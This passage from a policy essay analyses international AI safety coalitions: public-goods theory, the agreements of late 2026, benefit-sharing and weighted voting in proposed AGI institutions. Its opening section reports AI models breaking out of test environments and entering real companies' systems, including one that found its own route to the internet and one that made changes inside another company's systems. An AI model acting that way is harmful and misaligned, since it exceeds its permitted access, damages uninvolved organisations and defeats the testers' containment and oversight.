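Irregular, an Israeli company, tests AI models for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. In the summer of 2026, its customers began to disclose that models had reached outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic reported three such cases at the end of July.

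On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems and said that a mistake by Irregular had given the model access to the internet, as Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular, which had notified Meta of the breach, said that the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not broken out of a closed environment.

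Google confirmed its own case on 18 September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that during a test in May, Google's Gemini model entered the protected systems of three companies that it took for authorised targets. Irregular said that, through human error, a fictional company in the exercise had been given a name that matched a real internet domain, and that internet access had been left on unintentionally in some test environments. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* explains that Irregular told Google at the end of July, but Google made the case public only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google said it had seen no need to disclose the case because the model had done no harm.

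OpenAI also disclosed a case from one of Irregular's tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced the cases its customers disclosed publicly to one fault in a single test scenario. OpenAI's better-known breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a different cause. In that case, the model found its own way onto the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

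Irregular's fault shows that a developer can spend heavily on its own security and still depend on someone else's. But the developer's work on the model may matter too, so the fault does not make containment a pure weakest-link good. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company, whereas The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Meta's model had made changes inside another company's systems. If both accounts are right, the same fault led to different amounts of harm. However, Google was reporting on its own model, and the two tests may have differed in other ways.

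Developers are safer sharing a tester than using separate ones if one escape is enough for a disaster. Suppose every tester has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake that lets models escape. If four developers use four separate testers, the chance of at least one escape is about 19 percent. If they share one tester, it is 5 percent, although a mistake would then affect all four. If the damage grows in proportion to the number of escapes, the expected damage is the same either way. A shared tester also has to correct a fault only once. But each developer benefits when another pays for the tester's security, so all four may leave it to the others.

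The tester's customers would also need to learn about faults quickly. SC Media suggests that testers record the set-up of each test, so that a customer can check months later whether a newly discovered fault affected it. Victims cannot be relied on to report problems, since they may not notice them. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Google's seven weeks of silence probably hid little about the fault itself, which Anthropic and Meta had already made public, but it did hide how many companies the fault had affected.

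A larger public budget doesn't guarantee containment either. In August, Britain's well-funded AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own, in which its agents acted against real people during a cyber test (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In this case the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so they would have the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet controls, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It was ready to resume most of its testing around the start of October. A coalition that relied on the institute alone would have had to wait for those tests or find another tester.

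### When safety knowledge also makes models more capable

Teaching a careless member better safety methods is an obvious way to help it, but may also make it a stronger competitor. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures advance a model's capabilities and that others work only with advanced capabilities. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers can make it both safer and more useful. A leading developer may therefore keep its best safety method to itself, even if copying it would cost nothing.

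The danger posed by the least careful member depends on the kind of work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether joint research in four areas could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets or give a participant the chance to do harm. It concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

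Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what all sides already know. The main danger is that a government bends a standard to favour its own companies. Verification means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, so it need not reveal how to build a better model. But inspectors in a data centre may learn how its security works, and a rival that helps design the checking equipment could hide a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and offering rewards for finding flaws.

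Shared computing power is riskier because a partner can use it to train the kind of model that the coalition fears. Sharing evaluations is difficult because the methods testers use to draw out a model's full abilities can also improve models. For example, asking a model to reason step by step began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers have since built it into some of their products. A developer who wants a dangerous ability can also use a good test for it to measure progress. Tests for false or biased content pose much less of a problem.

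These are researchers' judgements about risk, and the paper does not weigh them against the benefits of cooperating in each area. Still, a side payment for better security would depend on verification, since the first state in the example has to know whether the third did what it was paid to do. If Bucknall and colleagues are right, rivals could develop verification methods together without revealing much about how to build models.

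A leader can sometimes hand over the safety measure itself. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Measures that protect model weights can be shared only in part. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could agree on general security standards and on ways for outsiders to check them without seeing the weights. Each laboratory would have to keep its particular defences secret, because a rival that knew them would know where they were weak.

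## Who joins, who stays out, and what is offered to bring them in

A government may be better off staying out of a safety coalition if the others will do the work anyway. Barrett studied the choice between joining and staying out in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), a paper on pollution treaties. Nobody can force a sovereign state to sign a treaty or remain in one, so he asked how many states would choose to stay.

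### Why four states hold together and five do not

Suppose ten identical states can each make one contribution to a shared good. The contribution costs 3.5 and gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 1. No state contributes alone, because it would pay 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten contributed, each would receive 10 and pay 3.5, and their net gains would add up to 65.

Barrett assumed that coalition members do whatever is best for them as a group. Each member who contributes gives up 3.5. Three members would not contribute, because each contribution would be worth only 3 to them together, but four would, because it would then be worth 4. Each of the four receives 4, for a net gain of 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop contributing and the one who left would get nothing, so all four stay.

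In a coalition of five, each member gains 1.5. A member that leaves gets 4 without contributing, because the other four go on contributing. They could threaten to stop if it leaves, but the threat isn't credible because each of them would lose its own gain of 0.5. The fifth member therefore leaves, and outsiders don't join the four for the same reason.

The four contributions are worth 40 to the ten states and cost 14. The coalition therefore produces a net gain of 26 out of a possible 65. Its members get only 2 of the 26, and the six outsiders get the other 24.

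| Cost of one contribution | Members of the stable coalition | Net gain it secures | Net gain if all ten contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

The stable coalition is always the smallest group whose members gain by contributing. Nine of the ten states cooperate only when the burden of contributing is so high that cooperation gains them little. When the ten could gain most, only two take part. Barrett concluded more generally that an agreement can keep many members only if full cooperation would be little better than none. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement achieves much.

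### When members differ or can shut others out

Transferring money among five identical members does not keep them all in the coalition. Together they gain 7.5, but each could get 4 by leaving, so keeping all five would take 20.

Payments work better when one state cares much more than the rest. Suppose one large state values every contribution at 3, while the nine small states still value it at 1. A small state loses 2.5 by contributing, so the large state can pay each of the nine slightly more than that and still come out ahead. This requires no coalition, because the large state gains from each payment whatever the other states do. The nine contributions give the ten states a combined net gain of 76.5, out of a possible 85.

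The large state keeps less than 4.5 of this after paying. It would gain 12 if four of the small states formed a coalition without its help, so it may wait to see whether they do. Inequality also does harm if the state with the most to contribute cares least. In AI, an American decision to hold back a dangerous model might matter more than anything eight smaller governments could do together.

Exclusion changes the result even when the states are identical. If only contributors receive the benefit, a state that leaves a coalition of ten gives up 6.5 and gets nothing, so all ten stay and secure the full 65. Partial exclusion can be enough. A member that leaves a coalition of five or more saves 3.5 and loses 1, so any reward for members or penalty for outsiders worth more than 2.5 will keep it in. The coalition is hard to start because a group of three would lose money, so no state wants to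 join until three others have.

A coalition can deny outsiders confidential warnings, computer chips and early access to models, but not the safety that comes from keeping a dangerous model off the market. Barrett's problem is therefore most severe for restraint, unless members tie restraint to something they can withhold from outsiders.

### What governments agreed in late 2026

Governments announced at least seven AI arrangements between September and November 2026. They differ in both purpose and membership, and none is known to be legally binding.

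| Arrangement | Date | Governments | US and China | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles | September | G20 members | Both | Light regulation, no new AI regulators |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | 22 leaders | Neither | Mandatory tests, a possible UN institution |
| Incident channel | 26 September | 2 | Both | Handling AI incidents |
| Paris declaration | 9 November | 9 | Neither | Evaluation, incident reports, accountability |
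| Children First Declaration | November | Dozens | Neither named | Children's use of AI |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November | 10 | US only | Security of supply chains |
| Shenzhen understanding | Described on 20 November | 2 | Both | Human involvement in military decisions |

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the September call. According to Hindustan Times (2026), the 22 leaders want developers to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds, though the text does not define them. The leaders of Britain, France, the United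 States and China were not among the 22.

Some of the same governments had just backed a text that takes the opposite approach. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles at a meeting in North Carolina. Under these principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official had announced in advance that Washington would press for this.

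The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that every G20 nation agreed. He may have meant every nation the host invited, since the United States left South Africa out of a G20 finance meeting the same year, according to iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*. If Lutnick is right, Australia, Canada and Germany supported both the principles against new regulators and the call to explore a new international institution, which was easy to do because neither text was binding.

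### Counting the signatures in Paris

Reports disagree about who signed the Paris declaration, partly because the list changed overnight. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose web page was last edited on the evening of 9 November, lists six governments, ten companies and four research and civil-society groups, with a note that the list is still changing. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI, without explanation.

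The latest available count, as of 10 November, is therefore nine governments and nine companies. The other six governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. News reports later that day, including *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), still gave the earlier figures of six governments and ten companies. The seven companies in the Libnanews account are those it describes as participating. The declaration remains open, but no one appears to have signed it since.

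The wording also varies slightly. The Dutch version and the one in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits the word. The difference matters little, because the word appears in a summary of the day's discussions and the signatories do not commit to any method of verification.

Besides the companies' promises on testing and shutdown, the declaration commits governments to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish findings that are not sensitive, and offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Governments will also explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. Each country's own authorities establish or recognise the safety standards, so no government has to accept a limit set by another. Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting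 that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews.

Britain and France signed in Paris but not in September, while Australia, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain signed in September but not in Paris. The September call has more than twice as many government supporters, even though it makes stronger demands. This need not contradict the idea that deeper agreements attract fewer members, because most of the September demands fall on companies or future negotiators. A government that endorses mandatory testing abroad has not yet taken on any burden itself.

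The Children First Declaration has broader support and a narrower purpose. French president Emmanuel Macron said the countries had agreed that no AI system should reach children without testing, assessment and authorisation, according to UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children*. That would be stricter than any rule in the Paris declaration. But the participants plan to achieve concrete results only by 2045, and they have promised work on health, nutrition and education as well as protection.

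### A supply-chain agreement and a conversation in Shenzhen

The San Francisco Declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the supplies needed for AI. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect sensitive technology from theft and illicit transfer, and to protect the ports, power systems and networks that AI supply chains depend on. They would set up five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, security hubs and resilience, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Enters 10-Nation AI Security Alliance Led By US* (2026).

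This is an economic security agreement. Its reported terms do not require anyone to test a model, report a loss of control or delay a training run. It could still help prevent the theft of model weights, which is dangerous wherever it happens, because its definition of sensitive technology includes software and knowledge. According to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the signatories want to protect these things because they could give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. A safety agreement would also have to cover accidents and misuse by its own members.

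Only Britain and Japan appear on both the Paris and San Francisco lists. The Daily Jagran's *India Joins US-Led Global Push To Protect AI Supply Chains* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco text soon afterwards, but there appear to be no later reports that they did. The European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined the wider initiative, Pax Silica, in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

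Pax Silica had 24 members by then, so fewer than half were among the first signatories in San Francisco. Some EU governments feared that broad American rules would limit their freedom to regulate, according to the Chinese report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026). It adds that the signatories had not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding joint export limits against China.

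The United States and China have agreed to less in writing. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The channel was not yet working when President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen two months later. Officials had planned to discuss how to warn each other about safety problems and share test methods.

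On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and at another mentioning only the launch of a "major military operation". A navy that let a machine choose a single target might break the broader version but not the narrower one, and without a written text neither government can hold the other to either.

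As of early December 2026, G20 leaders have yet to consider the Carolina Principles. They are due to do so at their summit on 14 and 15 December, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. Britain wants to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, which gives supporters of stronger rules another chance.

### Money, models and shares

None of the reported agreements compensates a reluctant state for accepting safety rules, though several proposals would. *Sharing the AI Windfall* examines what the United States could offer other countries in return for joining a coalition on safe development or for leaving the most advanced work to an American project. It cites Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which proposes that states regulate AI at home, prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities and share benefits to compensate members for the burdens of regulation.

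The United States could offer aid, electricity grids or disaster insurance to states that join. Money can compensate a state for a measurable cost, such as better security at a data centre, and the payer can release it in stages as inspectors confirm the work. Money is less likely to persuade a government that regards its own frontier model as a matter of national survival. A power grid gives the donor no further leverage over the recipient once it is built.

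Access to advanced models is easier to adjust. An American provider could offer a narrow medical model, a general model one to three generations old, or the latest model at limited speed. It could keep the weights on its own servers, monitor use and end access at any time. As in Barrett's example, access is the kind of reward that keeps a member in, because a state loses it by leaving. This works only while the shared model is better than what the recipient can get elsewhere, and the threat to withdraw access loses most of its force if a free model is nearly as good.

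A government could also receive a share of AI profits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests paying a percentage of profits from an AI-driven index and giving access to lucrative investment funds. But a member paid from a developer's profits loses money when the coalition delays that developer's model. Fixed payments avoid this problem, as do payments that the coalition suspends if the developer breaks the coalition's rules.

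Direct ownership brings influence as well as income. The Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, has invested €1.7 billion in the French AI developer Mistral. Its stake of around 11 percent made it the largest shareholder, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). A government with a similar stake might expect some say over the company's decisions, even if the coalition did not intend this.

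### Shutting outsiders out of trade

Coalition members can also penalize states that stay outside, for example by refusing to sell chips to those without adequate safety rules. The penalty has to exceed what an outsider saves by not contributing, which is 2.5 in Barrett's example. But members lose sales too, and those losses may fall on a few of them. The MATCH Act, a bill backed by American lawmakers, would stop ASML from selling and servicing more of its machines in China. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose this, according to IO+.

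Exclusion also encourages outsiders to replace what they cannot buy. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Even friendly governments react this way. In December, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, urged Europe to invest where dependence was most dangerous, because the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that ASML and Mistral plan to build European computing capacity. Europeans also have commercial reasons to build it, so the restrictions are only part of the explanation.

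Current American restrictions are a poor test of whether trade exclusion can induce a country to join a coalition. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to chips on 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, but did not publicly offer to relax the rules if China accepted safety tests. The reported terms of the San Francisco Declaration do not include such an offer either. Restrictions can slow a rival's development, but to induce it to join, they would need stated conditions that it could meet.

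### When sharing benefits means sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient enough to alter that balance. Monitored use of a model is benefit-sharing, while unmonitored access to the most powerful model, or a real vote on whether to deploy it, is power-sharing. A large gift of money can also be power-sharing if the giver cannot take it back.

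The difference between access to a model and control over it matters most for a state that would have to give up something it could not quickly rebuild. Suppose the United States asked China to stop developing its most advanced models in return for access to American ones. The United States could cut off that access after Chinese laboratories had lost their staff and fallen behind. China would therefore have reason to demand some control over the American models, but the United States would have reason to refuse, because sharing control would give away part of the lead the deal was meant to protect.

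When a provider can cut off access, the recipient has a reason to comply but little assurance that the access will last. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests ways to ease this problem. The two sides could move in small, reversible steps, with China halting its programme but keeping the means to restart it. They could also place valuable assets in escrow, which a party would lose if it broke the agreement. An international body could check that both sides were keeping their promises.

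These methods work only while the leading state would lose something by breaking its promises. If advanced AI made that state rich and secure enough to ignore sanctions and even nuclear retaliation, it could break any promise with little consequence. Other governments might refuse a deal just because they expected this. Power-sharing would have to start while they could still enforce it, but the leading state might see the least need to offer it then.

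### Treaties that wait for a trigger

A government may accept a future restriction more readily than one that binds it today. Under a conditional treaty, members agree in advance what they will do if a defined event occurs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that strict oversight begin when a training run exceeds a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's management and information security. A network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

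Computing power is a convenient trigger for regulation because inspectors can measure it, but the thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so it would have exceeded the lower thresholds. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so members would have to keep revising the threshold. Some researchers would revise it every couple of months, which is very fast for a treaty.

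A trigger based on what models can do would follow the danger more closely. But testers cannot yet certify that a model is safe, and governments could argue for months about whether an alarming result proves that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal to design tests whose results would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Another proposal would require developers to provide evidence of safety, so that development could not continue while the evidence was in dispute. The institution in the September call would need a similar trigger, though crossing it would only cause governments to meet.

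Governments may sign such a treaty early because they do not yet know whom it will restrain. They will know once the trigger comes, and the leading state may then have the most to lose from complying. Barrett's question is whether a state in that position would rather comply or leave. Having signed years earlier will not affect its choice unless the treaty has since given members something they would lose by leaving.

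A treaty can also be written to take effect only once enough states have ratified it. Suppose all ten states in Barrett's example must ratify before any has to contribute. A state that refuses then gets nothing, while one that ratifies can expect to gain 6.5, so all ten have a reason to ratify. Once the treaty is in force, however, any state can leave and get 9, because the other nine would rather continue than stop.

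### The dispute over a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that democracies should coordinate their AI rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. He treats universal membership as a longer-term hope. Ryan (2026) summarises and criticises the plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*.

A small group can agree on a text more easily because fewer governments have to approve it, and allies that already exchange intelligence can share test results too sensitive for a public declaration. If the members control most of the world's advanced chips, they can also set terms for buyers. American companies already own most of these chips, and Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies make equipment or components that rivals struggle to replace. "Chips for Peace" would use benefits such as access to chips to attract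 more members over time.

Ryan objects that the dangers would cross the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people anywhere, and a coalition cannot inspect laboratories in countries it has excluded. He also argues that states are more likely to follow rules they have helped to write. Amodei's plan includes poorer countries only as possible recipients of benefits, though their weak health systems and computer defences may leave them more exposed than the members. China also objects to exclusive groupings, and as a country outside the group it has an interest in doing so. Its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by saying that AI should benefit all humanity.

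Ryan points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which included rivals from the start, as a better precedent. He concedes that broad negotiations can fail, as they did in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons. He sees this as a reason to start designing AI verification early. He would begin with a UN process and give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards.

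The nuclear precedent also offers some support for starting small. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty in 1967, before most other countries agreed to its terms. Unlike the founding members in Amodei's plan, the two states were enemies. A small group can negotiate quickly and still include the rival whose conduct worries it most, though the unfinished channel between Washington and Beijing shows that such talks are not always quick.

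Legitimacy matters less for developing tests than for restricting training. Five allies can develop a reliable test without anyone else's permission, and outsiders can adopt it if they find it useful. If the same five wanted to stop a training run in a sixth country, they would need that country's consent or a way to coerce it. A coalition could therefore begin with joint testing among allies, but it would need rivals to join before a worldwide limit on training could work.

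The United States is, for now, outside both the September call and the Paris declaration. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but that the technology needed watching. A coalition of democracies that hoped to use American chips as its main inducement would first have to persuade the United States to join.

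## How contributions are turned into votes

A government that pays for most of a coalition's work is unlikely to accept the same say as one that pays almost nothing. In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) conjectured that the more unequally members contribute to an international institution, the more unequally they control it, and they framed this so that case studies could test it. Large contributors ask for extra influence, and the other members grant it because they need the money or cooperation.

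Of the project's eight case studies, only Thomas Oatley's tested this conjecture. It concerns the European Payments Union, through which western European countries settled their trade debts after the Second World War. The United States supplied the hard currency and wanted the union to have a strong hold over European governments' economic policies. The United States obtained majority voting on the managing board, so no single European government could block a decision there, and gained further influence by attaching conditions to its aid. But the Europeans limited the board's authority, and each could veto its decisions in a larger organisation.

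Koremenos and colleagues call this modest support. The largest contributor did gain influence, but some of that influence came from aid instead of votes, and the vetoes went to the governments receiving the money. They also observe that most international institutions give every member the same number of votes, with a few important exceptions such as the International Monetary Fund. A voting rule alone is therefore a poor guide to who controls an institution.

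### Four ways to pay and vote

An *assessed contribution* is a membership payment set by an agreed formula rather than chosen by the payer. Under *weighted voting*, members hold different numbers of votes, often in proportion to what they pay. A coalition can have either without the other, as the founding texts of four older bodies show.

| Body | Founding text | How members pay | How members vote |
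|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Convention of 1953 | By national income | One vote each |
| Intelsat, the satellite organisation | Agreement of 1971 | Investment in proportion to use | By investment share on the board, one vote each in the assembly |
| Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol | Amendment of 1990 | Richer countries pay, on a United Nations scale | Two thirds of all, including a majority of donors and a majority of recipients |
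| International Atomic Energy Agency | Statute of 1956 | By a formula modelled on the United Nations scale | One vote each, with two thirds needed for the budget |

CERN's members have equal votes, but the large contributors still got much of what they wanted. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members voted to build the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Germany and Britain held out because they wanted France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, to pay more. The council left the vote open until December, by which time the two hosts had offered extra money. In 1996 Germany, burdened by the cost of reunification, pressed for lower payments, and the council cut every member's contribution.

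In 1982 the general conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, rejected Israel's credentials. The United States, the agency's largest contributor at about a quarter of the regular budget, walked out and withheld its money for several months. It returned the following year, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. Under the agency's statute, a member loses its vote once it owes two years' contributions, but this penalty takes effect slowly, while the absence of a large contributor hurts the agency at once. The statute also reserves seats on the governing board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI coalition could likewise guarantee seats to the countries with leading developers without giving them extra votes.

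The Multilateral Fund pays poorer countries to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. On its 14-seat executive committee, four of the seven donors can block a decision, and so can four of the seven recipients. No donor can do so alone, however much it pays. The United States opposed new money for the fund in the spring of 1990 but gave way in June. Under the treaty, the arrangement does not bind anyone in dealing with other environmental problems. Russia later left its contributions unpaid for years, and the fund carried on with what the other donors gave. A similar rule might suit an AI coalition in which some states pay others to be more careful, because neither group could rewrite the terms without the other.

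Intelsat tied votes to money most closely. Under the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), each investor's share matched its percentage of total use of the satellites, subject to a minimum. Investors received their capital back with compensation, and all users paid the same rates for the same type of service. The organisation could finance separate satellites for some members only with everyone's approval. Otherwise, the members who wanted them had to pay for them and would own them.

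The United States had much more power under the interim agreements of 1964 than under the 1971 agreement. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reports that it started with 60.1 percent of the votes. Votes were weighted by estimated telephone traffic, and counting long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, raised the American share. That share could fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5 percent. The US government kept the United Nations and poorer countries out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to favour one vote per country.

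Intelsat secured this quick start by promising to renegotiate its initial agreement. The definitive agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited the American vote to 40 percent, regardless of how much the country used the satellites. It also ended management of the system by COMSAT, an American company, after a transition period. The United States therefore lost its majority through negotiation rather than a dispute over unpaid bills. Wealthy members lost interest later, when rival satellites and fibre-optic cables gave them alternatives, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

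An AI coalition that tied votes to contributions would first need to choose what to measure. Suppose the United States and Britain set up a joint testing body and voted in proportion to what they paid. If they paid according to the size of their economies, the United States would have about 88 percent of the votes. If they paid according to the number of notable models they developed in 2025, it would have 98 percent. But if votes were based on what the two governments now spend on their main testing bodies, it would have only 14 percent. None of these formulas would give a country votes for delaying its models, a contribution that is much harder to measure than Intelsat's telephone traffic.

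### When a vote has no power

A member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power to decide the outcome. The Banzhaf index measures that power by taking every combination of yes and no votes that the other members could cast and calculating the share in which the member's own vote would change the result. Some versions rescale the figures so that they add up to 100 percent across all members.

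In 1958 the European Economic Community gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each in its council, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the community's commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had nearly 6 percent of the votes but could never change the result on these proposals. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so their votes in favor always added up to an even number, and Luxembourg could never raise the total from 11 to 12.

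Intelsat's interim rules had a similar effect on some of America's allies. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent of the votes, and the Europeans held 31.4 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. The Europeans had negotiated as a bloc, so suppose that they also voted as one, and that the other three allies voted together as a second bloc.

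| Type of decision | Power of the United States (60.1% of votes) | Power of the Europeans (31.4%) | Power of the other three allies (8.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| American votes plus 12.5% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| American votes plus 8.5% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

When the rule demanded another 12.5 percent, the United States and Europe each needed the other's consent, and the other three allies could not affect the result. After 60 days, either Europe or the other three allies could supply the missing votes. Europe then had no more power than those three, although it held almost four times as many votes. It could no longer block a budget forever, but the United States still needed some allied support.

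The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but allies with similar interests tend to vote alike. Intelsat made most decisions unanimously under the interim rules. The index also leaves out pressure applied outside the vote, such as Germany's ability to withhold money from CERN.

### What 52 percent would decide

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The proposed project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere without permission.

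There would be nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Votes would follow equity, meaning ownership of the project:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other eight founders together | 15% |
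| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A non-member country is in good standing if it does not train frontier models without permission and does not attack members. Qualifying countries would split half of the reserved equity equally and the other half by population.

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the reserved equity were free and the other investors split that cost in proportion to their holdings, the United States would contribute about $578 billion, the other eight founders about $167 billion together, and later buyers the remaining $255 billion or so. Unlike payments to a testing network, this money would also buy a share of the profits.

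A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could decide them alone. The other eight founders would have no voting power on these questions, because all the other members combined could not outvote it.

Major decisions would include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and which limits to place on the goals and rules that developers train into it. Each would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. Any four founders could therefore block a decision. The United States could also block one by itself, because everyone else together would hold at most 48 percent of the votes.

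If the American votes alone were enough to pass the first test, the United States would still need five of the other eight founders to pass the second. The American vote would be decisive in 93 of the 256 ways the other eight can vote, or 36 percent. Each of the other founders would be decisive in 35 of 256, or 14 percent. The United States would hold 28 times the average equity of the other founders but have less than three times the voting power of each.

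The rule about founders helps small countries most. If the eight split their 15 percent in proportion to economic size, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 percent, yet its consent would count as much as Germany's towards the six required. It might not have a seat on the project's board, however, because only countries that provided more than 1 percent of the investment would get one.

### How the draft treaty counts the votes

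The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal omits the test that protects the other founders and requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. This may be an oversight, since the proposal describes itself as work in progress and the draft is supposed to spell out the same plan. But without that test, a great deal depends on how the treaty counts the votes.

Companies and individuals could buy equity but would receive no votes for it. The draft does not specify whether their equity would still count toward the total used to calculate the two-thirds majority. If it did not, and companies bought the whole 23 percent open to them, only the remaining 77 percent would carry votes. The United States would then have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent. That is slightly more than two thirds, so it could make every major decision alone.

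The draft also leaves unclear whether the reserved 10 percent would carry votes. It lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members would receive on top of what non-members get, which suggests that a non-member's reserved equity would carry no votes. If none of the reserved equity did, only the founders' 67 percent would remain as voting equity.

| Equity counted in the total, if companies hold 23% | Total | American share of the votes |
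|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except the companies' equity | 77 | 67.5% |
| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% |

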